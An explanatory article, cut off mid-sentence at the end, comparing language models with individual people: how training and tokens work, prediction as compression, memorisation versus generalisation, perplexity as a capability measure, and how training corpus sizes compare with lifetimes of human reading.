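# Language models as compressed records of human writing: what they read, remember and generalise from, compared with individual people

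## Language models, text and the terms of the comparison

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large ones. Developers make such a model by feeding it an enormous body of writing, more than thousands of people could read in their lives, and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions are good. The writing then stays behind. What people use afterwards is a file of numbers far smaller than the text, and out of that file come long passages of famous books as well as answers to questions that nobody had ever written down. Researchers can measure, at least in part, how much of the text survives in the file and how far a model gets beyond it, and they can put the results beside what psychologists know of human memory. ("Reading", for a model, means processing text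 during training. The word is a convenience and implies nothing about understanding.)

### One sentence through training and use

Before a language model processes a sentence such as "The dog barked at the cat," a separate program cuts it into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a long calculation that takes the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The result depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the calculation. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them.

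The parameters start out random, so after "The dog barked at the" an untrained model rates every token about equally likely. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "cat", and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made "cat" more probable. One sentence provides several such exercises, because the model must also predict "barked" after "The dog". In *K2-Horizon*, a technical report on six openly released models, the K2 Team (2026) describes a document as a dataset in which every token is a label for the context before it. On this view, an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" is one wrong label among many right ones, and the team keeps documents that contain such errors.

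Each adjustment during training has little effect on its own. After trillions of tokens, though, the model may well give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses this example to explain to lawyers what training stores.

When somebody types a prompt, the model produces its list of probabilities, and a separate rule picks one token from the list. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. If the rule always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will in principle give the same text every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, "Harry" will sometimes be followed by "Potter" and sometimes by "Truman". The parameters do not change in either case.

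Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge, mixed body of text called the training corpus. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge and general command of language. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as the question "What did the dog bark at?" followed by the sort of reply a user would want. Reinforcement learning requires tasks with outcomes that can be scored. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters towards the attempts that scored well. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning separately in five fields, including web search and scientific reasoning, then combined the weights of the five resulting models into one model and fine-tuned it again. Other developers order the later stages differently.

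### Parameters and prompt

A model can hold information in its parameters and in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The dog barked at the postman", followed by the question "What did the dog bark at?" A competent model answers "the postman", even if its parameters make another word more likely after "barked at the". The parameters do not change, so the model cannot draw on that sentence in a new conversation. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this use of information or examples in the prompt.

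Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, compares what is in a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to working memory. A model's answers about a book are often roughly right, but they get much better when the relevant chapter is pasted into the prompt. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his interviewer, Patel, quantified the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), that is roughly 0.07 bits of storage for each token read. Each token in a prompt occupies about 320 kilobytes of memory while the model works on it, some 35 million times as much.

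The ratio is less informative than it looks. The 320 kilobytes are working space, and recording which token stands at a given place takes only about 18 bits, even with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens like that of the larger K2-Horizon models. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the other side of the ratio. He doubts that the compression is so dramatic, because most tokens carry little information. For example, a reader who has got as far as "The dog barked at" learns almost nothing from the next word, "the". Still, Karpathy's practical point about the pasted chapter does not depend on the ratio.

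The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When the system fetches a web page, it adds the page to the prompt. A correct answer from ChatGPT may therefore not depend on anything the model's parameters store about the subject.

### A compressed record of text, with additions

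Calling a language model a compressed record of text means, first of all, that its weights take up much less space than the text it was trained on. Users of the finished model get the weights without that text. The K2 Team's released training data fill 21.6 terabytes. The weights of their 7-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes, about 1/1,200 of that size, and those of their largest model take up 758 gigabytes, about 1/28. These ratios are rough because they depend on file formats, and few developers release the data needed to calculate them.

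Since early 2023, people have disagreed about what kind of record a language model is. Ted Chiang's New Yorker essay *ChatGPT is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) likened ChatGPT to an image file that keeps a picture's general look but loses the exact detail. The loss is hard to notice because the approximation is grammatical prose. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, instead compares the model to frozen orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from juice, and generation adds some randomness back. This analogy allows for new text of the same kind more easily than Chiang's does.

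Language models retain some texts much more completely than others. Lemley and Cooper report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given a snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, generated nearly the whole book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. They add that even the people who build a model typically cannot point to the weights that hold a particular text. A model is "compressed" in the technical sense that it is a compact representation that supports good prediction, but its training texts cannot generally be unpacked from it like files from a ZIP archive.

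The description is also incomplete, and becomes more so every year. The K2 Team trained four of its models on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were written by other models, including reasoning on 250 million mathematical problems. The team left most of this material unverified, neither checking the solutions against reference answers nor running the generated code. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes small models trained only on generated text. PleIAs started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had models turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. This text still derives from human writing, through both the articles and whatever the generating models had read, but only indirectly.

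Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters according to which of the model's attempts succeeded, and it can reward a solution that appears in no document. However much ability this creates, a current model is a record of human writing, of machine writing based on it, and of many scored attempts at tasks.

### Reciting a poem, adding two numbers

Memorisation is the retention of information about particular training texts, beyond what general knowledge of such text would give. A model that follows "Tyger Tyger, burning bright" with Blake's next line has memorised part of the poem, because no general knowledge of English would single out those words. Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data, such as correctly adding 48,307 and 6,915 when that sum appears nowhere in the corpus.

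Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, quantify the distinction by comparing how many bits it takes to convey a text to two readers. Both know perfectly how texts of that kind arise but have never seen this one, and the second also has the trained model. The difference is what the model has memorised, written as H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, M), where X is the text, Θ the true process behind such texts, M the trained model, and H the uncertainty that remains. If the first reader needs 40 bits for a line of the poem and the second needs 3, the model has memorised 37 bits about that line. Their example of a correct answer that doesn't show memorisation is the value of 2 to the power 100, which has 31 digits but can be calculated by a reader who knows arithmetic. Since nobody knows the true process behind real text, they use another model, trained on much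 more data, as a stand-in.

A single correct answer does not show whether a model stored the answer or computed it with a general method. For example, 147 + 291 = 438 is short enough that it may well appear in a corpus of trillions of tokens. A third possibility is that the model used a shortcut, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that the models it tested did so. They wrote the answer from left to right, so they had to produce the hundreds digit before working out the rest, and they used only the tens column to predict whether to carry a one. With two numbers this nearly always works, because the tens column leaves the carry uncertain only when its digits add up to exactly nine. With four numbers it fails much more often. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the tens digits add up to nine, and a one carried from the units makes ten. A model that uses only the tens column will miss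 the carry into the hundreds and start its answer with 7, when the correct answer is 808.

Testing a model on more sums helps to show whether it is calculating answers or recalling them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives accuracies of 98.5 to 100 per cent on simple addition for four models that had no special training in arithmetic. Models that score this high are unlikely to be recalling individual sums, but the scores alone don't show whether they use a proper method or a good shortcut. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) argues that the errors are more informative, because a model that can add arbitrary numbers probably follows something like the school procedure, while systematic failures suggest that it relies on surface patterns or remembered examples.

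A model that recites a training text has not necessarily memorised it, because a capable model will sometimes produce the text by predicting well. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54 per cent of cases. It did the same for 1.84 per cent of comparable passages from after its training cutoff, so about a quarter of the apparent recall needed no memory. With fifty tokens the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, which made a match much stronger evidence of memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes a cleaner but expensive test, in which a large model is trained twice, once with a given text and once without it. If both versions do well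 on the text, they are generalising. Exact matching can miss some memorisation because, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes, models can piece a memory together from several near-duplicates of a passage.

A test question can be absent from the training data but still be of a familiar kind, like the sum of two five-digit numbers that nobody has written down. A question is out of distribution if it differs in kind from what the model was trained on. Karpathy ran into this with nanochat, a program he had written in an unusual style. In remarks that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in October 2025, he complained that coding models kept misunderstanding the program because they remembered too well how people typically write such things. This is one programmer's experience with the models of that year, and deciding whether a case differs in kind is partly a matter of judgement.

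Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus. Researchers can check for it by searching the corpus if it is public. Otherwise, they can hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models restore the missing options of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, far more often than chance would predict. A model may score highly on such a test only because the questions were in its training data.

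### Whom to compare a model with

A language model can be compared with people on how much they have read, how much of it they remember, and how far they generalise beyond it. Researchers can measure reading by counting tokens or words. To study memory, they estimate how much models store, recover text from them, and run recall experiments with people. Generalisation is the hardest to measure because testing it requires problems whose answers the learner has not already seen, and these are hard to find for a model that has read much of the public internet.

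All three comparisons depend on whether the human side is one person, a person with a library, or a whole literate culture. The Llama model that reproduces a Harry Potter novel does so better than almost any individual reader could from memory, but worse than a person with a copy of the book. A system with web access is most naturally compared with a person who is allowed to look things up, and in that comparison memory matters less than skill at finding and using sources. A whole culture is the closest match for the breadth of the corpus, but it also produced that corpus, through the work of an enormous number of writers over centuries.

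Whether a language model is compared with one person or with a whole culture can decide how well it appears to do. It looks worst when its reading is compared with one person's and its discoveries with a culture's, because it has read vastly more than the person and discovered far less than the culture. If the comparisons are swapped, the same model has read no more than the culture wrote and may have proved theorems that most individuals never could.

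## Theory: why predicting text amounts to compressing it

We need a unit to compare how much a model and a person keep of what they read. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, provides the bit. Its founder, Claude Shannon, showed in 1948 how many bits a good code should use for a message of a given probability, with more probable messages needing fewer bits. A program that gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next can therefore encode a text in few bits. Better predictions shorten the code by a calculable amount.

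### From probabilities to bits

An outcome with probability p should get a code of −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2, like the result of a coin toss, gets a one-bit code. Each further halving of the probability adds another bit, so less likely words get longer codes.

Suppose a model has read "The dog barked" and the next four tokens are "at", "the", "cat" and a full stop. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. A code that treats all tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 as equally likely needs log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits per token, or about 66 bits for all four. The model saves about 59 bits by using what it has learned about English and about dogs.

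Most probabilities do not give whole numbers. A token with probability 0.9 should cost 0.15 bits, and no separate code word can be that short. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, gets round this by turning the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe how to do it with a language model. For the dog, the steps are:

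1. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch for every token in the vocabulary, each as long as that token's probability. Say "at" gets the stretch from 0 to 1/2.
2. The sender keeps that stretch and divides it in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the next token. "The" gets a quarter of it, say from 1/8 to 1/4.
3. "Cat" gets an eighth of what remains, say from 10/64 to 11/64.
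4. The full stop gets half of that, from 20/128 to 21/128.

The final stretch has a length of 1/128, the product of the four probabilities. Seven binary digits, 0010100, are enough to identify it, because every number that starts 0.0010100 in binary lies inside it. The receiver runs the same model, so it can redraw the same divisions. The number falls between 0 and 1/2, so the first token is "at", and the receiver repeats the procedure until the text is complete. However long the text is, the code is within about two bits of the ideal length.

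The training loss, which pretraining reduces, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually occur. In the example it is 7/4, or 1.75 bits per token. This is also the average code length, so lowering the loss shortens the code. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, developers usually take natural logarithms, which gives the loss in nats instead of bits (1.75 bits is 1.21 nats). They also report perplexity, which undoes the logarithm. Here it is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

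The loss cannot fall to zero on text in general. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor who knows the true probabilities. When a model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, its loss is that minimum plus an excess caused by its errors. Training can reduce only the excess, and nobody knows exactly how large it still is.

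### What comes back exactly and what is lost

"Language models compress text" can mean that a model and a short code together reproduce a text exactly. This compression is lossless and works on any text, including text the model has never processed, but text the model predicts badly needs a longer code.

A language model's parameters alone are a lossy record of its training corpus, although they are often taken to contain the whole corpus in compressed form. Recovering the exact text also requires the codes, which nobody supplies with a released model. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) reports a test on one megabyte of news articles from 2026, encoded with Qwen3-14B, an open model that Alibaba released a year before the articles came out. The code took 0.599 bits per byte, or about 75 kilobytes, while the common compression program gzip needed about 378. The model can restore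 the articles letter for letter from those 75 kilobytes, but without them it can only write other articles that sound like news.

Recovering a training text from the model may take a lot of extra code or almost none. The Llama model that reproduced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, for example, needs hardly any to recover it. The theory doesn't determine how many bits each parameter can store on average, so this has to be measured by experiment.

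### Charging for the model

A compression program can cheat. If its author puts the whole of *Hamlet* inside the program, the "compressed" play is a message of no length at all. A two-part code prevents this by adding the size of the decoder to the size of the message:

total length = bits for the text, given the model + bits for the model

Delétang and colleagues measured compression with and without the second term, using a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind trained almost entirely on text. They also trained small models on a tenth of the Wikipedia data. The results below give compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

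| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model's size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

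Chinchilla compressed photographs better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract reports even smaller files, at 43.4 and 16.4 per cent of the original size, but these figures do not match its table.) The model can hardly have relied on memory, since its training corpus consisted of web text, code and books. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the pattern of the numbers within each 2,048-byte piece and uses it to predict the rest. Not every good text predictor can do this, since the small model compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of everything else.

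In the last column Chinchilla fails completely, because its parameters take up 140 gigabytes and it saves less than one. But the parameters stay the same size however much text the model compresses. Greene calculates that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, would save enough space compared with the compression program zstd to make up for the size of its parameters after about 2.9 gigabytes of news. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model adds less than a tenth of one per cent to the size of the team's training data. So even when the parameters are included, a language model can count as a compressor of its training corpus, though not of a single book.

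A sender can also avoid sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same random, untrained model. The sender uses it to encode the first batch of text, which takes many bits, and both sides then train their copies identically on that batch. The second batch takes slightly fewer bits, and the process continues through the rest of the text. In this scheme, called prequential coding, the total code length is the sum of all the losses during training, plus the length of the small training program. A model that learns quickly therefore has a shorter code than one that stays bad for a trillion tokens and then becomes excellent. The final loss doesn't measure this difference, which matters a good deal when comparing models with people, who learn language from far less text.

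### How predictable English is

In 1951 Shannon published an early estimate of the entropy of English that used a human predictor. He had a reader guess a text one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses each letter took. With a hundred letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon pointed out that the reader's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from these counts alone. The reader's brain serves as the shared model. Shannon estimated from the guesses that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4.75 for a blind choice among 26 letters and a space.

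In 2023 *LLMZip* replaced the reader with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and got 0.709 bits per character. Its test text came from Wikipedia, which was also in LLaMA's training data, so some of the compression may have come from memorisation. Greene's news articles and his other recent text, a papal encyclical from May 2026, avoid this problem because both appeared after the model he used, Qwen3-14B. The model needed 0.599 bits per byte for the articles and 0.560 for the encyclical. (A byte is one character in nearly all English text.) It needed 1.874 for *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote largely in a language of his own, even though the book had been in print since 1939 and may well have been in the training data.

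These figures are upper limits on the entropy of such text, because a better model could get lower ones. They show that the preceding text largely determines each next letter of English, and that a model can learn to use this to predict articles it has never processed. They don't show that a 14-billion-parameter model has reached Shannon's lower bound, because Shannon's text had no punctuation or capital letters and his reader saw only a hundred letters of context at a time.

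### Whether better compression means more ability

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the link between compression and ability in 31 open models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web text, Python code and mathematics papers, using the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They then compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each field.

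Part of the explanation must be that bigger models with more training do better at everything. But the linear relationship held across models from several developers, with different data and tokenisers. The study covered only base models, which have only been pretrained. Fine-tuned models are no longer optimised to predict arbitrary text, so their compression is harder to interpret.

In November 2026 OpenAI made the same link the basis of a policy proposal. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. It gives the losses of OpenAI's models on company code they had not trained on, and suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on such figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a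 log-perplexity of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, which is a fall from about 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token.

So a model that does new mathematics encodes text less than a quarter more compactly than the model behind the first ChatGPT. The small difference seems less strange given that the loss is an average, in which the one token a proof depends on counts no more than a comma. For the same reason, the size of a fall in loss is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase).

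METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reanalysed the OpenAI data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the trend line, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

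People disagree about how significant the break is. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and computing power then arrived all at once. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that there is little test data and that the curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. This is the most interesting difficulty for the theory, because the indices should show one if loss and ability moved together closely.

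The period before the break supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet nobody who used both would call them equally able. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that loss measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text and does not depend on reinforcement learning.

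Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on a broad capability index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. Together these predicted the scores well (R² = 0.90, where 1 would be perfect). But at a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code made its newer models look better than they were.

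A capable model can also have bad perplexity. Ivanov imagines a model that might be brilliant but never outputs the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its code for any text containing a Z is infinitely long. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the same case to argue that developers could game a limit on perplexity. On this evidence, compression measures what pretraining has achieved very well, but it poorly reflects what developers do to a model afterwards.

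### The blurry JPEG and the rules of arithmetic

Ted Chiang's 2023 essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG opens with a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house and found that the copy gave three rooms of different sizes the same area. The photocopier compressed images to save memory, and because the three labels looked similar, it had stored only one and printed it in all three rooms. The wrong labels were still sharp and readable. Chiang regards ChatGPT's false statements as the same kind of error, in which plausible text replaces information lost in compression.

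His more important argument is that lossy compression of text is easy to mistake for understanding. When students explain something in their own words instead of reciting it, we assume they have understood it and not just memorised it. A program that has kept only the gist of the web has to paraphrase because it has lost the exact wording, so it seems to understand more than a program that recites the text.

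The standard reply is that, beyond a certain point, understanding a text is the best way to compress it. Chiang gives this reply himself, with arithmetic as his example. Suppose a file contains a million sums of two five-digit numbers and their answers. A compressor that cannot add needs about 17 bits for every answer, or two megabytes for all the answers. One that can add can store an addition program of a few hundred bytes instead. Similarly, a compressor that has only a few observations of one planet might as well store the positions, but the law of gravitation saves a great deal of space across thousands of pages about planets, tides and cannonballs.

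Chiang thought GPT-3 failed this test, because it got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. That evidence is out of date, because later models rarely get simple addition wrong. He also suggested that if a company was willing to train new models on a model's output, that would be a sign of the output's quality. The K2 Team trained on some 10 trillion tokens of model output.

The reply shows that having the rule helps a compressor produce the shortest code, but not that training will find the rule. Small adjustments to billions of parameters may settle on something else, such as the shortcut for carrying described in the first section. A model that looks only one column ahead cannot determine a given carry in about one case in ten. Over a five-digit sum, this uncertainty adds less than half a bit to the code. The shortcut therefore achieves more than 97 per cent of the saving that real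 addition would bring, and learning the full rule would improve compression only slightly. Because sums are rare in ordinary text, the average improvement across the training data is smaller still.

The argument that compression favours rules over stored answers is strongest for two-part codes, where a table of a million answers takes far more bits than a short program. In practice, developers pretrain models with a loss that doesn't count the size of the parameters, so a model can lower its loss by storing the answers to sums that recur often. When nearly every sum is new, only a general method will keep the loss down. Whether a model learns rules therefore depends on how varied its data are and how much capacity it has, and researchers have to establish it case by case. Chiang's image is accurate for only some of what a model retains.

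People also compress what they read and see, and one comparison suggests that they do it differently from language models. The 2025 paper *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Chen Shani and colleagues, used data from classic psychological experiments of the 1970s, in which people sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a much more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers then used an algorithm to cluster the vectors that represent the same words in language models. The clusters matched the human categories well above chance, but the vectors reflected typicality only weakly.

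Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories on a trade-off between two quantities: the information needed to say which category an item belongs to, and the detail lost by treating all its members alike. The models' clusters were more efficient by this measure. They conclude that models tend towards aggressive statistical compression, while people keep distinctions that are less efficient by this measure but help them reason and act in varied situations. However, the scoring favoured the models because it measured lost detail as the spread of the models' own vectors within each category, which the clustering algorithm tries to minimise. Human categories also serve practical purposes, such as letting a bird keeper predict that a penguin will not fly away.

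## Counts of input: how much text models read and how much language a person meets

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. We can estimate the difference because some developers publish the sizes of their training corpora, and psychologists have measured how much speech children hear and how fast adults read.

### Published corpora, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT, on 300 billion tokens and listed the sources in its paper. Filtered web pages supplied about 60 per cent of the tokens, pages that Reddit users had linked to 22 per cent, two collections of books 16 per cent and Wikipedia 3 per cent. About 93 per cent of the words were English. OpenAI repeated the sources it considered best, so GPT-3 processed Wikipedia more than three times but did not process most of the filtered web pages.

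Four years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on fifty times as many tokens. This fits the growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, had found for training text (Fortune, 2024). At that rate the largest corpora would have passed 90 trillion tokens by 2026, but the published figures are much smaller. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and Alibaba gave 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in the same year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports more than 32 trillion.

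The makers of the strongest models publish less. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training data in 2023, citing competition and safety, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic nor Google discloses the size of the corpora behind its leading models. (Google does for Gemma, its family of smaller open models.)

Developers who release their models' weights usually report the number of training tokens but not the full mixture of data. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on such models. Twenty-nine gave the number of training tokens, but only two described the data mixture fully enough for others to rebuild it. The second figure is uncertain because language models classified the reports and often disagreed on this item. The sample also left out models whose documentation links to no paper, which probably makes the field look more open than it is.

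### What the tokens consist of

The K2 Team's corpus of 22 trillion tokens is one of the few that a developer has described in detail. *K2-Horizon* reports the mix on which the final one was based. Web text makes up 36.8 per cent of its tokens, worked solutions to mathematical and programming problems 24.3 per cent, texts that demonstrate planning and other kinds of reasoning 16.4 per cent, ordinary program code 13.4 per cent, and instructions with answers 4.1 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is in languages other than English, a share that the team later raised to about 7 per cent.

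Models wrote most of the solutions, reasoning texts and answers, which together make up nearly half the corpus. This matches the 10 trillion model-written tokens the team reports. The true total may be higher, because the "web text" includes large public datasets in which about three quarters of the tokens are model-written rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs based on web pages.

The team had a program append questions and answers to its best web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs in the text. These added tokens may well teach a model something about counting letters, but a person who had read the page would learn nothing new about its subject from them.

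*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of Swiss models trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the data is in languages other than English. The project removed every website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies made years earlier, and lost about 8 per cent of its English text as a result.

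The Apertus total of 15 trillion tokens also includes repeats, so the amount of distinct text is somewhat smaller. In the last stage of pretraining, the developers sampled the highest-rated code twice. They also inserted selected passages from old books up to 128 times to study memorisation.

### The supply of human text

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the stock of usable public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The full paper, first posted in 2022 and since revised, bases the number on the size of Google's index. The index holds around 250 billion web pages, and the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. That makes roughly 440 trillion tokens, and the median rises to 510 trillion once the researchers allow for the uncertainty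 in each figure.

They then assume that only 10 to 40 per cent of the text is good enough for training, and that developers can usefully train on it several times, which multiplies its effective size by up to five. Counting the repeats makes the stock look larger beside a corpus than it is. Without them, the indexed web holds about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text. A corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's, if people had written all of it, would be roughly a sixth to two thirds of that.

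The same paper estimates that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. That is only about 75 to 200 words a day for each of the roughly 5 billion internet users, and much of this text is private or of little use for training.

### Words heard and words read

Measurements of the speech around young children range from about 100,000 to 1 million words a month. A child at the top of this range would hear about 36 million words by the age of three, which is a rough upper bound. Many of these counts come from small recorders that children wear all day, and they include speech between adults.

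Estimates for older children differ by a factor of ten. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) puts the total at 10 to 100 million words by adolescence. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 million to 1 billion by age 13, extrapolated from a 2017 study of recordings.

The top of the second range, a billion words in 13 years, cannot be right for speech. That is about 210,000 words a day, which would take more than 23 hours to say at 150 words a minute. Extending the measured monthly rates to age 13 gives 16 to 156 million words. Reading adds to this, but very few children could read enough to reach a billion.

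In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading speed. English-speaking adults reading silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words.

### Eighteen thousand lifetimes

Take a person who reads for two hours every day for 60 years at 240 words a minute:

240 × 120 minutes × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 630 million words

This is a lot of reading, equivalent to about 7,000 novels. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or some 18,000 such lifetimes. One person reading day and night would need roughly 89,000 years. The same calculation for other models gives:

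| Model | Year | Training tokens | Lifetimes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 360 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 18,000 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 15 trillion | 18,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 18,000 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 43,000 |
| K2-Horizon (four of the six models) | 2026 | 22 trillion | 26,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | over 32 trillion | over 38,000 |

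The ratio depends heavily on how much the person reads. Somebody who reads for 20 minutes a day would need 107,000 lifetimes to read the 15 trillion tokens, and somebody who reads for eight hours a day would need 4,500. Counting speech also changes the ratio. If our two-hour reader also hears a million words a month for 75 years, the total rises to about 1.5 billion words and the ratio falls to 7,300. The corpus is between 70,000 and 700,000 times as large as the 16 to 156 million words that a child may have heard by age 13.

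The choice of words per token matters much less. Villalobos and colleagues use 0.8, which raises 18,000 lifetimes to 19,000. Neither words-per-token figure suits program code, which has no clear equivalent of a word. Leaving out the model-written part of the K2 Team's corpus cuts its ratio from 26,000 to about 14,000.

The gap remains under any plausible assumptions. A person who read for eight hours a day at 300 words a minute for 70 years would read only a three-thousandth of Llama 3's corpus. So "thousands of lifetimes" holds for any recent model in the table, but the exact number means little.

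### What a word count leaves out

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has estimated how much vision adds. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries one byte per second:

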